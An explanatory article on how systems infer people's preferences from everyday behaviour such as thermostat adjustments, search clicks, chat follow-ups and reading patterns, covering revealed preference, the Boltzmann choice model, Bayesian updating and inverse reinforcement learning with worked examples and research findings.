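# Learning preferences from everyday interaction

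## What learning preferences from everyday interaction means

Learning preferences from everyday interaction means inferring what a person wants from things they do anyway, such as clicking links, editing drafts or turning up a thermostat. The alternative is to ask them, with a questionnaire or a rating button. Economists have drawn conclusions about preferences from purchases since the 1930s, software researchers have done something similar with mouse clicks since the 1990s, and the same idea is now used in chat assistants and household robots. The behaviour is plentiful and requires no extra effort from the person. It is also ambiguous, because the person was trying to get something done rather than inform a machine, and a single act usually fits several wishes.

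For example, a heating controller in a flat with one resident sets the temperature and records every change the resident makes, but cannot ask questions. In this simplified case, the resident prefers either 19 degrees or 21. One evening, the resident turns the dial up from 19 to 21. This suggests a preference for 21, but the resident might have come in from the rain or have an elderly visitor, and might go back to 19 tomorrow. The controller has to set the temperature using an uncertain estimate of the preference, then record what the resident does next.

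Some thermostats on the market work roughly this way. According to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, the device learns from people's temperature adjustments and changes its own schedule. In another mode, it only suggests changes, which the owner can accept or reject.

### Preferences, reward functions, policies and posteriors

A preference is a ranking of outcomes or of ways of acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that an agent evaluates one thing relative to another. The things ranked are best thought of as outcomes, not objects. Whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they mean to burn it or build with it. Similarly, the resident setting the thermostat cares about comfort and perhaps the gas bill, not the number on the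 dial. The ranking can also change with the situation. *AdaHome* (2026), which presents a smart-home assistant, gives the example of a user who says "make the room comfortable" and usually wants bright lighting but sometimes wants it dim.

A reward function turns the ranking into numbers, with higher numbers for what the person prefers more. A machine can use them to weigh a slightly warmer room against a slightly larger bill, which it could not do with only a ranking of temperatures.

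A policy is a rule for acting, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes as a mapping from states to actions. Some policies give probabilities of actions instead of a single action. A policy can be as simple as a lookup table, such as a heating schedule that sets the temperature to 21 degrees at seven on weekdays. The distinction between a policy and a reward function matters because a machine can copy a policy without representing what it is for. If the resident moves to a draughty house, the old schedule may heat the rooms too late, but the reward function, which concerns comfort, still applies.

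The controller never observes the reward function, but it can assign a probability to each of a set of hypotheses about it. Before any evidence, it might treat 19 and 21 as equally likely. After the resident turns the dial up, 21 becomes more likely and 19 less likely, though not impossible. These updated probabilities are called the posterior.

### The machinery: reinforcement learning and language models

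Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). An agent acts, its environment responds, and the agent uses the response to choose its next action. If the reward function leaves out something the resident cares about, the policy will generally not account for it.

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. That training gives it broad abilities that aren't specific to any one task. Chat assistants are language models with further training.

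Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples chosen to produce a particular kind of behaviour. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes a common additional stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers, a separate reward model learns from the rankings to score answers, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. Both kinds of training change the same parameters that encode the model's knowledge and skills, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) stresses, so an engineer can't later remove either one as a separate layer. A user can erase what a Nest thermostat has learned with a reset command, but there is no equivalent command for a preference trained into a model's parameters.

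### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement someone gives on purpose, such as a star rating or a stated wish. Implicit feedback is behaviour that has some other purpose but still gives evidence of a preference. *Feedback by Design* (2026) lists clicks, skips and dwell time (how long someone stays on an item) as typical examples.

Explicit and implicit feedback can be hard to tell apart. *Feedback by Design* counts corrections as explicit, yet a person who tells an assistant "make it shorter" mostly wants a shorter answer, and only incidentally gives evidence about their general taste. The same action can also be either kind of feedback. Turning up the heating because the room is cold is implicit. But Google's *How manually changing the Nest thermostat schedule affects Auto-Schedule*, written for earlier models, tells dissatisfied owners that they can teach the thermostat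 by turning the ring a few times until it learns, and an owner who follows that advice is giving explicit feedback. The difference is the owner's purpose, which the thermostat does not observe.

The main argument for implicit feedback is that there is more of it than explicit feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined a chat tool for software developers. Users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns, while about 67% of conversations contained a follow-up message that could be analysed for sentiment. A follow-up may not show whether the user was satisfied, however. *UXBench* (2026) reports a similar gap for complaints. In 40,000 sampled sessions with AI assistants, users gave 65 explicit dislikes, repeated a request 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times.

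Explicit statements also have problems. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used a public dataset in which 1,396 people first said how much seven qualities of an AI response mattered to them and then rated responses from 21 language models. Their stated priorities matched how they perceived the responses but revealed little about which concrete features they rated highly. Requests made in passing were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave less weight to length in their ratings. Because ratings are also explicit feedback, the study does not show that observing behaviour is generally better than asking. It does suggest that asking people for their priorities in the abstract is a weak way to find out what they will like.

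It is hard to infer a preference from a single request. In *UPSHIFT*, Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) treat satisfaction as something hidden that follow-up messages reveal indirectly. They point out that any one follow-up may reflect a change of topic or a factual correction instead of a lasting taste. They assume that whatever recurs across a user's sessions is closer to a preference.

### Whose preferences

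When the controller heats the flat to 21 because the resident likes 21, the ranking is the resident's and the controller holds an estimate of it. An agent has preferences of its own when its experience leaves it with a ranking that steers its choices and does not stand for anybody else's. (One theory of such agents, active inference, treats preferences as beliefs about which outcomes the agent expects to bring about.)

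Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can have preferences in any fuller sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes mentalists, who hold that preferences are states of mind. On their view machines have none, although a machine can behave as if it were choosing according to a ranking. Functionalists identify a preference by the role it plays in producing behaviour, so they can accept that a machine has preferences. The heating example doesn't depend on this dispute, because the only preferences in it are the resident's.

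### The interaction loop

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys assistants that adapt to individual users. It describes the process as a closed loop in which stored preferences influence what the agent does, and the results refine those preferences. A much simpler device can work the same way.

1. The resident acts, turning the dial from 19 to 21.
2. The controller records the change and the time. It has no record of the visitor on the sofa, so no later step can take the visitor into account.
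3. A model interprets the record, for instance by raising the probability that the resident likes 21.
4. The controller stores the result. This could be a posterior, a changed schedule or a written note that the resident likes warm evenings.
5. A later decision uses what the controller stored: the next day it heats the flat to 21 before the resident comes home.
6. That decision shapes the next behaviour. The resident walks into a room at 21 and leaves the dial alone.

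The problems start at the last step. The resident may have left the dial alone because they were content, or because they didn't notice the temperature or didn't think it was worth getting up. And because the room was already at 21, the controller gets no evidence of what the resident would have done at 19. From then on, the controller's own settings partly determine the evidence it learns from.

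Products make different compromises at different points of the loop. On earlier Nest models, according to Google, every adjustment initially goes into the schedule, but later an adjustment must occur on more than one day to have an effect. This prevents a single rainy evening from changing the schedule, but it also slows the response when the resident's habits change. The automatic schedule uses only temperatures that a person has set at least once. This keeps it close to the evidence, but it will never try 20 degrees if nobody has set it, even if the resident would be happier at that temperature. The assistant in *AdaHome* stores each confirmed or corrected action as a new entry in memory, without retraining its language model, so a consistent change in behaviour gradually outweighs the older entries.

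A system can store a user's preferences in a form that people can't read. Wang and colleagues compare a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while answering) before and after a user's follow-ups, average the differences over that user's sessions, and add this average to the activations when the model answers a new question. The method changes neither the model's parameters nor the prompt. In tests with 40 simulated users, every version they tried did better than the unadjusted model on new topics. Another language model with access to each simulated user's profile judged the results, so it is still unclear how well the method works for real people.

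### Where the idea came from

Revealed preference is the oldest of the three main roots. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. In the simplest form of the method, one option counts as at least as good as another if someone chose it when both were available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not adopted Samuelson's definition, but they still use the method to derive rankings from observed choices and to check whether those choices are consistent.

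The objections to the definition also apply to machines that learn preferences. One is that choices depend on beliefs, which can be wrong. A resident who sets the dial to 25 because he wrongly thinks the radiator will then warm the room faster does not want 25 degrees. Another is that choices depend on the choice set, the options a person could have taken. The encyclopedia gives the example of a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple in the basket but takes an apple when there is also an orange. Her tastes are the same in both cases, but she declines the apple when it is the only fruit left because taking it would be rude. It is therefore safer to treat a choice as evidence about a preference than as the preference itself.

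Microsoft's Lumière project, which began in 1993, brought this kind of inference to office software. It estimated what help a user needed at that moment, which is narrower than a lasting preference. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how the team first put human experts in the machine's place. The experts sat in a separate room, watched people work in Excel and typed advice that appeared on a second screen. They could often work out what a user was trying to do, but with much uncertainty, and bad advice misled users, who took it seriously and started trying the features it mentioned. The experts then took this as a sign that they had guessed right and gave more of the same advice, so the sixth step of the loop went wrong even though humans were making the inferences.

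The team also learned from the study to look for menu searches, a sudden pause after activity, an undo, and a dialog box closed soon after opening. The prototype for Excel translated raw mouse and keyboard events into patterns like these and fed them into a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilistic links between needs and observable behaviour. The network estimated the probability of each of about 40 problems, and the probability that the user wanted help at that moment. Older actions counted for less. A small help window opened when the probability of wanting help passed a threshold the user had set, which could happen if someone searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and stopped. The system also kept a persistent profile of tasks the user had completed and help topics they had read.

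Much of this did not reach customers. The Office Assistant, the on-screen character that shipped with Office '97 in January 1997, covered far more user goals than the prototype, up to thousands in each application. But it drew its inferences from only a few recent actions, showed them only when the user asked for help, and kept no lasting profile, so it lacked most of the loop's storage.

Much later work builds on the mathematics of inverse reinforcement learning. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes it as the reverse of reinforcement learning, because it infers a reward function from behaviour instead of deriving behaviour from a reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and worked out which reward functions would make it so. A great many would. For example, a resident who always leaves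 the thermostat at 21 degrees may love that temperature or may be indifferent, since every setting is equally good to someone who does not care. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell picked a reward function under which the observed policy stands out as much as possible from worse ones. They call this a heuristic, and it does not show that the chosen function is the true one. Identifiability is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one preference.

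Later researchers applied the same reasoning to behaviour that nobody meant as a demonstration. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue that people constantly "leak" information about what they want, and that a robot can interpret each act as a roughly sensible choice from a set of options. The paper uses the Boltzmann choice model, in which people choose better options more often. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that they preferred it stopped to whatever it was about to do, and can apply that lesson on other occasions. But the robot has to assume what the options were, and if it assumes wrongly, it may learn the wrong thing from a sensible act.

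## The signals in everyday behaviour and how reliable they are

To learn a preference from an act, a system needs to know what the person did, what they could have done instead and why they did it. Recording the act is easy, but the system usually has to guess the rest. The table lists some common signals, the comparison each one implies, and other possible explanations for the behaviour.

| Signal | What the person chose | What they chose it over | What else could explain it |
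|---|---|---|---|
| Click | One item in a list | Items they saw and passed over | It was at the top, or its headline was misleading |
| Dwell time | Staying on a page | Leaving it | The page was long or confusing, or the person left the room |
| Accepted suggestion | The system's proposal | Doing the work themselves | Accepting took less effort |
| Ignored suggestion | Carrying on without it | Accepting it | They never noticed it |
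| Edit | The new wording | The draft wording | The draft contained a factual error |
| Follow-up message | Asking for a change | Accepting the answer or giving up | The first request was unclear, or they changed their mind |
| Manual override | A new setting | The current setting | A visitor, a large bill or a misunderstanding of the device |
| Mouse or eye movement | Attention to one passage | Attention to another | The layout, scrolling or a difficult sentence |

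Inaction is the weakest of these signals, because someone who ignores a suggestion or leaves a sentence unedited may not have looked at it. Accepting a suggestion is more informative, but a tired person who accepts an email program's "Sounds good!" may just have wanted to avoid typing. An edit gives the system both the rejected and the chosen wording, and researchers have built systems that learn from the difference. But not every edit reflects taste. Deleting "I hope this finds you well" probably does, while changing "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" corrects a fact.

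### Clicks and reading time

People click on a search result partly because of where it appears in the list, an effect known as position bias. They look at the top results more and trust the search engine to have put the best result first. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) used eye tracking to distinguish these two causes as 34 students answered ten questions with Google. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often, but clicked the first far more.

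This could have been because the first result was better. In a second round with 22 students, the researchers therefore secretly swapped the top two results for some participants and reversed the whole page for others. Separate judges rated the results without seeing Google's order. In the swapped condition, the judges preferred the second result in 36 cases. The students clicked only the first result in ten of those cases and only the second in seven. The numbers are small, but a better result in second place had no clear advantage over a worse one at the top.

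On the reversed pages, where the results near the top were worse, students clicked on worse results. A click therefore meant only that a result looked like the best of those the student had considered, not that it was good.

Joachims and colleagues' remedy was to treat each click as a comparison with the skipped results above it. Suppose someone clicks the first, third and fifth results. They probably saw the second result before clicking the third and decided against it, so the rule ranks the third above the second. It also ranks the fifth above the second and fourth. It doesn't rank the first result, which the person may have clicked only because of its position, or the sixth and seventh, which they may never have reached.

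Comparisons derived this way agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% between two judges. Agreement was 83% when the researchers reversed the order of the results. The rule assumes that people saw the results they skipped, which was only roughly true. Before clicking the third result, students had looked at the second 83% of the time and the first 74% of the time, although the eye tracker missed some glances.

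A rival rule, that a clicked result is better than the unclicked one just below it, agreed with the judges 84% of the time on normal pages. That score can mislead because Google had already put most of the better results higher up, so someone who clicked the first link every time would have produced 62% agreement. On reversed pages, the rule's accuracy fell to 70%.

The remedy also requires a list of the items the user chose from, and many apps offer several routes to the same item. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) analysed six months of records from a mobile news app. About 65% of clicks came through headline sections. Where a recommendation list existed for the day of the click, the clicked article was on it only 11.3% of the time, against 9.1% expected by chance. So for most clicks, the reader was not choosing from the recommendation list, and the app had no record of which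 other headlines the reader had noticed.

Reading time is even harder to interpret. Joachims and colleagues review earlier studies in which people tended to spend longer reading news stories and web pages that interested them more. But in a study of people searching for information, reading time did not indicate whether a document was relevant, because it varied too much between people and tasks.

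### Manual changes to a thermostat

When a resident changes a thermostat by hand, there is at least a record of the setting they rejected. Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, studied these changes using data from 27,764 thermostats, which the owners had agreed to share through the manufacturer, ecobee. The data included temperatures, settings and motion-sensor readings at five-minute intervals.

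Kane and Sharma worked mostly on isolating changes that might reflect one person's comfort. They concentrated on about 1,400 homes that reported a single occupant and, among these, on homes where the occupant had made at least ten manual changes. They separated manual changes from those made by a schedule, a motion sensor or an electricity company, and kept only the manual changes that came within two hours of the previous change, with the resident at home throughout. When people were home, the motion sensors detected them only about a third of the time, so the researchers counted gaps of up to 30 minutes between detections as time at home.

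Larger corrections came sooner. Half of the 2°F (about 1°C) corrections came within 28 minutes of the previous change, and half of the 8°F (about 4.5°C) corrections came within 15 minutes. The figures for all homes were similar, at about 30 and 17 minutes in the heating season.

These times leave out residents who fetched a jumper and left the dial alone, so they are not a general measure of how long people put up with discomfort. About a quarter of the manual changes came within ten minutes, and Kane and Sharma suggest that these residents had noticed the new setting or expected it. Some may have reacted to the display before they felt any colder.

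Mistaken ideas about thermostats also distort the signal. A resident may set the dial to 25 to warm the room faster, a mistake Kane and Sharma call valve theory. Most home systems switch the heating on until the room reaches the set temperature, so a higher setting does not warm it faster, and the resident may get too hot and turn the dial down again. A controller that counts both settings as preferences will overestimate how warm the resident likes the room.

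This kind of fiddling seems to be common. More than half of the manual changes replaced a setting that the same user had chosen. About 20% of users tended to make several further changes after the first, which Kane and Sharma attribute to the valve theory. Another 52% made one further change, and Kane and Sharma suspect that these people understood the thermostat but misjudged what would feel comfortable. That is a guess, because the researchers had only the records and interviewed no one. The pattern also weakens their measure of discomfort. They treat the size of a correction as the distance from comfort, which is accurate only if the new setting was the right one.

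People also adjust the thermostat for reasons other than comfort. In the heating season, 57% of manual changes increased energy use. The rest reduced it, and some of those were probably made by people going to bed or leaving for work. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (2026), a review of research on home heating, adds that residents also override systems they find opaque or intrusive, so they may be reacting to the automation rather than the temperature. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026) examines thermostat settings after an emergency request to save energy. If a household turned down its heating to cooperate, a controller that inferred a preference for cold rooms would be wrong once the emergency ended.

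### Mouse and eye movements

Chat assistants give users few links to click, so Chang, Gomez and colleagues looked for signs of preference in how people read (*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, 2026). For their dataset, IFLLM, they recruited 59 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and collected 1,336 questions the workers asked chatbots about Wikipedia topics. For 695 of these, the workers saw answers from two models side by side and said which they preferred. The website recorded the mouse's position about ten times a second and used the workers' webcams to estimate where they were looking.

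The answers came from capable models, and the workers did not know the topics well, so a reward model that used only the text predicted their choice 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Another model, which also used reading behaviour, reached 64%. Its inputs included the time spent on each answer and how far down the worker had read, since people tended to finish the answer they liked.

The 64% is probably somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful inputs using all their data, including the comparisons they then tested the model on. With every input included, accuracy was 61%, still better than with the text alone.

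The mouse data was more useful than the gaze data, since accuracy was 61% without the mouse data and 63% without the gaze data. Part of the reason is that long answers overflowed their boxes, and workers had to move the pointer into a box to scroll. For short answers, the pointer and the gaze were only weakly related. The mouse signal might therefore be weaker in an interface where the whole page scrolls. Layout also affected the gaze data, because workers read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one.

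Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and had another model score the results out of ten. Predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points. Predictions that used mouse data but not gaze data raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze data cut the gain to 0.19, even though those predictions were the most accurate. The researchers suspect that the reward model had fitted noise in the webcam data.

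### The dispute over follow-up messages

Follow-up messages carry more detail than a click, because people often say what was wrong. Researchers disagree about how useful this is. Both sides sort the messages into praise and four types of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for something that was missing.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled user messages by hand in 109 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS. More than half of the messages later in a conversation contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Praise was rare and sometimes misleading. In LMSYS, some came from users who had talked a model into a harmful task and were encouraging it to continue. Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on negative feedback.

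They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two sets of new answers to requests that had led to a complaint. For the first set, they gave it only the original request. For the second, they also gave it the first answer and the complaint. They then trained two small language models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set, and did this for both collections of conversations. If complaints contain useful information, the second set should produce better models.

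Training on answers informed by complaints raised scores in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench, a test of 80 short two-part questions. Vicuna, for example, scored 6.86 instead of 6.38 when the training data came from WildChat. But on WildBench, which uses longer and more complex requests, it lowered scores in all four comparisons, in the worst case taking Mistral from 51.7 to 31.8. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, and a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely.

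They also used a reward model to compare the new answers directly. It rated the version informed by the complaint higher only 48% of the time, even when the complaint was included in its input.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, suspected that the judges were at fault. In their first experiment, they had a model insert four kinds of error, such as a reversed condition or a missing safety detail, into good answers to 500 difficult prompts. This gave them 2,000 damaged answers for which they knew what a correct repair would look like. A large model and a small one then revised each answer, with and without a simulated user comment explaining the problem. The comments raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96%, and the small model's by more than 30 percentage points.

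The second experiment used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The share of issues fixed rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. For cases where only the revision informed by the complaint fixed the problem, the researchers asked a strong language model which revision was better. It chose the revision that fixed the problem in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without feedback changed style more often, and they argue that the judging model was biased towards such changes.

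The results on real conversations need some caution. Another language model judged whether each revision fixed the issue by checking whether it addressed the complaint, and only one of the two revisions was written with access to that complaint. When people checked a sample of these judgements, they agreed with the model only weakly, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.81 for the deliberately damaged answers, so the evidence from that experiment is much firmer.

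The two papers also measure different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that a complaint about an answer helps a model repair that answer. They expect the benefit to carry over to training but did not train any models. Liu and colleagues did train models, and tested whether they became better at answering other people's questions. A biased judge could explain their 48%, and perhaps some of the fall on WildBench, but nobody has shown that it does. For now, there is considerably stronger evidence for using a complaint within the same conversation than for training on it.

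Neither paper is mainly about personal taste. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints that would not apply to everyone asking the same question, and give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The filter discarded about half of the complaints, the ones an assistant would most need to learn one user's preferences.

### Why people do things they would rather not do

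Even when a system interprets an act correctly, the person may not want more of the same. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host could refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably be right.

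They turn this into a model of someone scrolling through posts or videos. An impulsive part of the person, system 1, reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to it, the person moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise a reflective part, system 2, decides whether to stay. The model uses four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is interested.
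- *W* is the value of what the person could be doing instead.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which the paper calls "moreishness".

A session has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the person sees 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that, system 1 keeps them scrolling for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of those costs them *W*. Adding the phases together gives:

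expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected benefit is negative, the person does not open the app at all.

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1, *q* is 0.8 and *p* is 0. The average session is five items long and the benefit is 5. The company then changes its content, and the average session grows to eight items. If *q* rose to 0.875, the benefit is now 8. If *p* rose to 0.75 instead, the benefit has fallen to 2. The company cannot tell from session length whether it has helped or harmed its users.

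If the company keeps raising *p*, sessions keep getting longer until they reach ten items, when the benefit is zero. Beyond that point the user quits altogether. The longest sessions therefore come from content that leaves the user no better off than staying away. This happens even though the company in the model wants to make its users happy and uses session length only to measure whether it has.

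Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's wishes as the person's real preferences. This is a philosophical choice, and someone who thinks impulsive pleasures count just as much would draw a less gloomy conclusion. In their model, system 2 decides whether to open the app, so returning the next day is a more reliable sign of value than staying another hour, although it shows only that the person expects some benefit.

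Evidence from social media and news apps shows similar gaps, though it is less clear-cut than the model. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) reports that in experiments at Twitter, people spent more time on the platform when it ranked posts by likely engagement than when it showed the newest first. It cautions that people scroll more automatically than they answer surveys, so their behaviour may not match what they say they value.

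Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared what young American adults engaged with to what they said they wanted. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but had not engaged with them significantly more.

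The study, with a final sample of 20 people, cannot show how common the gap is, because the researchers wanted to interview people who had one and excluded four who did not. The threshold was also low, since participants counted as having a gap if they engaged with low-quality news after giving that type of content one coin or less, and an even split would have given each post only 1.25 coins.

In the interviews, participants arranged a feed for a fictional user. Their feeds were less similar to an engagement-ranked feed than randomly ordered feeds were. But the engagement figures came from the posts' original audiences on Facebook, so this part of the study compared the participants' ideals with other people's behaviour. One participant did describe the problem from their own experience, saying that after they liked a single conspiracy post, they received a flood of similar ones.

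Park's news app provides a larger sample of ordinary behaviour. Among 698 readers with both a list of stated interests and a record of clicks, the category they clicked most was one of their stated interests 77% of the time, compared with the 55% to 62% expected by chance. The overlap between the stated interests and the three most-clicked categories averaged only 0.23, where 1 would mean that the two lists were identical. Chance would give about 0.14 to 0.16.

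Some of that mismatch comes from how the overlap is calculated. A reader who lists six interests cannot score above 0.5, because the comparison uses at most three clicked categories. Many readers had also clicked very little, and the overlap rose to 0.30 among those with at least five clicks. The rest of the mismatch need not come from weakness of will. Most clicks came through headline sections, where a reader who signed up for sport and science may open an election story because it is the biggest news of the day.

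## Inferring a preference from a choice

Once a system has recorded a choice and the alternatives, it needs a rule for turning the choice into evidence about the person. Most methods start from an assumption about how someone with a given preference would behave, then calculate which preferences would make the observed behaviour likely.

### The Boltzmann choice model

The Boltzmann choice model assumes that people usually choose what is best for them but sometimes slip, and that expensive slips are rarer than cheap ones. It gives the probability of a choice as

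P(*a* | θ) = exp(β*R*(*a*; θ)) / Σ exp(β*R*(*a′*; θ))

- *a* is the option the person chose, and *a′* stands for each option in the choice set in turn.
- θ (theta) is a hypothesis about what the person prefers, such as "this resident's ideal is 21 degrees".
- *R*(*a*; θ) is the reward of option *a* if that hypothesis is true.
- β (beta) is how reliably the person picks better options. At 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they choose the best option almost every time.
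- exp is the exponential function, which turns any reward into a positive number, and Σ adds these numbers up over the choice set so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Jeon and colleagues offer a justification for the exponential. Suppose all we know about a person is that their choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average. The Boltzmann model has the highest entropy of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, so it builds in the fewest further assumptions. This is a reason to use the model when little else is known, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

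In the heating example, suppose the resident can choose 19, 20 or 21 degrees, and the reward for each setting is minus its distance in degrees from their ideal. For someone whose ideal is 21, the rewards are −2, −1 and 0. With β at 1, the exponentials are 0.14, 0.37 and 1, which add up to about 1.50. Dividing each by the total gives the bottom row of this table.

| Resident's ideal | Probability of choosing 19 | Probability of choosing 20 | Probability of choosing 21 |
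|---|---|---|---|
| 19 degrees | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 21 degrees | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

Bayes's rule then reverses the direction of the reasoning, from the probability of a choice given a preference to the probability of a preference given a choice:

P(θ | *a*) = P(*a* | θ)P(θ) / Σ P(*a* | θ′)P(θ′)

P(θ) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the choice, and the sum runs over all hypotheses. If the controller starts with even odds and the resident chooses 21, the posterior for the 21-degree type is 0.67/(0.67 + 0.09), or 0.88. A second choice of 21 raises it to 0.98.

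The result depends heavily on β. With β at 0.25, the resident is much more erratic, and one choice of 21 gives a posterior of only 0.62.

A later choice of 19 cancels exactly one choice of 21. After two choices of 21 and one of 19, the posterior is back at 0.88, and after one of each it is 0.5. The order makes no difference, because the calculation treats the preference as fixed and any choice against it as a slip. If β were infinite, slips would be impossible, so the first choice of 21 would rule out the 19-degree type and a later choice of 19 would rule out the only type left.

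The calculation also treats each choice as a separate piece of evidence. If the resident turns the dial up twice on the same evening for the same visitor, the two turns amount to one piece of evidence, but the controller will still reach 0.98.

The controller also cannot discover a preference that isn't among its hypotheses. If a resident chose 20 degrees every night for a year, the obvious explanation would be that they like 20 degrees. But the controller has no such hypothesis, and both types choose 20 with probability 0.24, so the posterior would stay at exactly 0.5.

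Finally, choices alone cannot separate β from the size of the rewards, because the formula uses only their product. Doubling every reward and halving β gives the same predictions. If a resident usually picks 21, those choices don't show whether the resident cares a lot but chooses carelessly or cares a little and chooses precisely.

### From one choice to a whole route

Some preferences show up only in a series of actions. A driver who dislikes hills makes dozens of turns, and no single turn reveals much. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning deals with this by treating the whole route as one option. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the formula as

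P(route | θ) = exp(θ · *f*(route)) / *Z*(θ)

Here *f*(route) is a list of the route's features, such as its length and how much of it is uphill. θ is a list of weights, one for each feature, and the route's reward is the weighted sum of its features. *Z*(θ) is the sum of the exponentials over every possible route, like the Σ term in the thermostat example. There is no separate β because the weights already include it.

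To find the weights, a program starts with a guess and works out which routes the formula predicts. If real drivers climb fewer hills than predicted, it lowers the weight on hills. It keeps adjusting the weights until the predicted averages match the real ones. Of the many probability distributions that match those averages, the formula produces the one with the highest entropy, which is where the method gets its name.

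*Z*(θ) is hard to compute because it sums over all possible routes, and a city has an enormous number of them. *Driving Behavior Modeling* replaces them with a small set of candidates, which makes the sum manageable but brings back the problem of guessing what the driver could have done. Preparing the data can also discard most of it. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) started with over 1.7 million GPS traces from 442 taxis in Porto and kept 19,359 after filtering out very short trips, trips with loops and several other kinds.

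The largest published application is *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), which covers a road network with about 200 million states. The study measures how often the predicted route exactly matches the driver's. A hand-designed rule based on travel time and penalties matched about 43% of drives worldwide, and the learned reward function matched about 50%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For two-wheelers, which the researchers could test only in selected cities, the relative gain was 24.1%.

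The study also shows a practical reason to learn a reward function instead of a policy. A policy has to specify which way to turn at every junction for every destination, while a reward function needs only a score for each road segment. Google can compute these scores in advance, and an ordinary route-finding program can then search for the route with the best total score.

Assumptions about human error made some difference. In the smaller set of cities, the best method built on a planner that always takes the highest-reward route matched 48.5% of drives, compared with 50.3% for the best method that allowed for noise. The form of the reward function mattered more. The maximum-entropy method matched 45% with a simple weighted sum of features and 50% with a richer function that included a neural network.

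These figures measure how well routes were predicted, which is not quite the same as knowing what drivers want. The trips came from people using active navigation, so many drivers were probably following a route Maps had already suggested. A driver who follows the suggestion reproduces the app's earlier ranking, whether or not they agree with it.

### Corrections, off switches and doing nothing

Jeon and colleagues' framework, reward-rational implicit choice, extends the Boltzmann model to acts that don't look like choices between outcomes, such as a shove or a sentence. These acts have no reward of their own, so the framework needs a grounding function as well as a choice set. The grounding function translates each option into something the robot might do, and the robot can then compare the rewards of those behaviours.

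Suppose a person pushes a robot arm away from a vase. The choice set contains every push they could have given, and the grounding for each push is the robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the position where that push would leave the arm. The robot can learn from the size of the push as well as its direction. If the person moved the arm 5 centimetres when they could have moved it 20, they probably wanted it moved about 5.

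Instructions can also be treated as choices. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have said so, and the robot can take into account that they didn't. People judge a robot against what they expected it to do, so the framework treats a scolding as a preference for the expected behaviour over the actual one.

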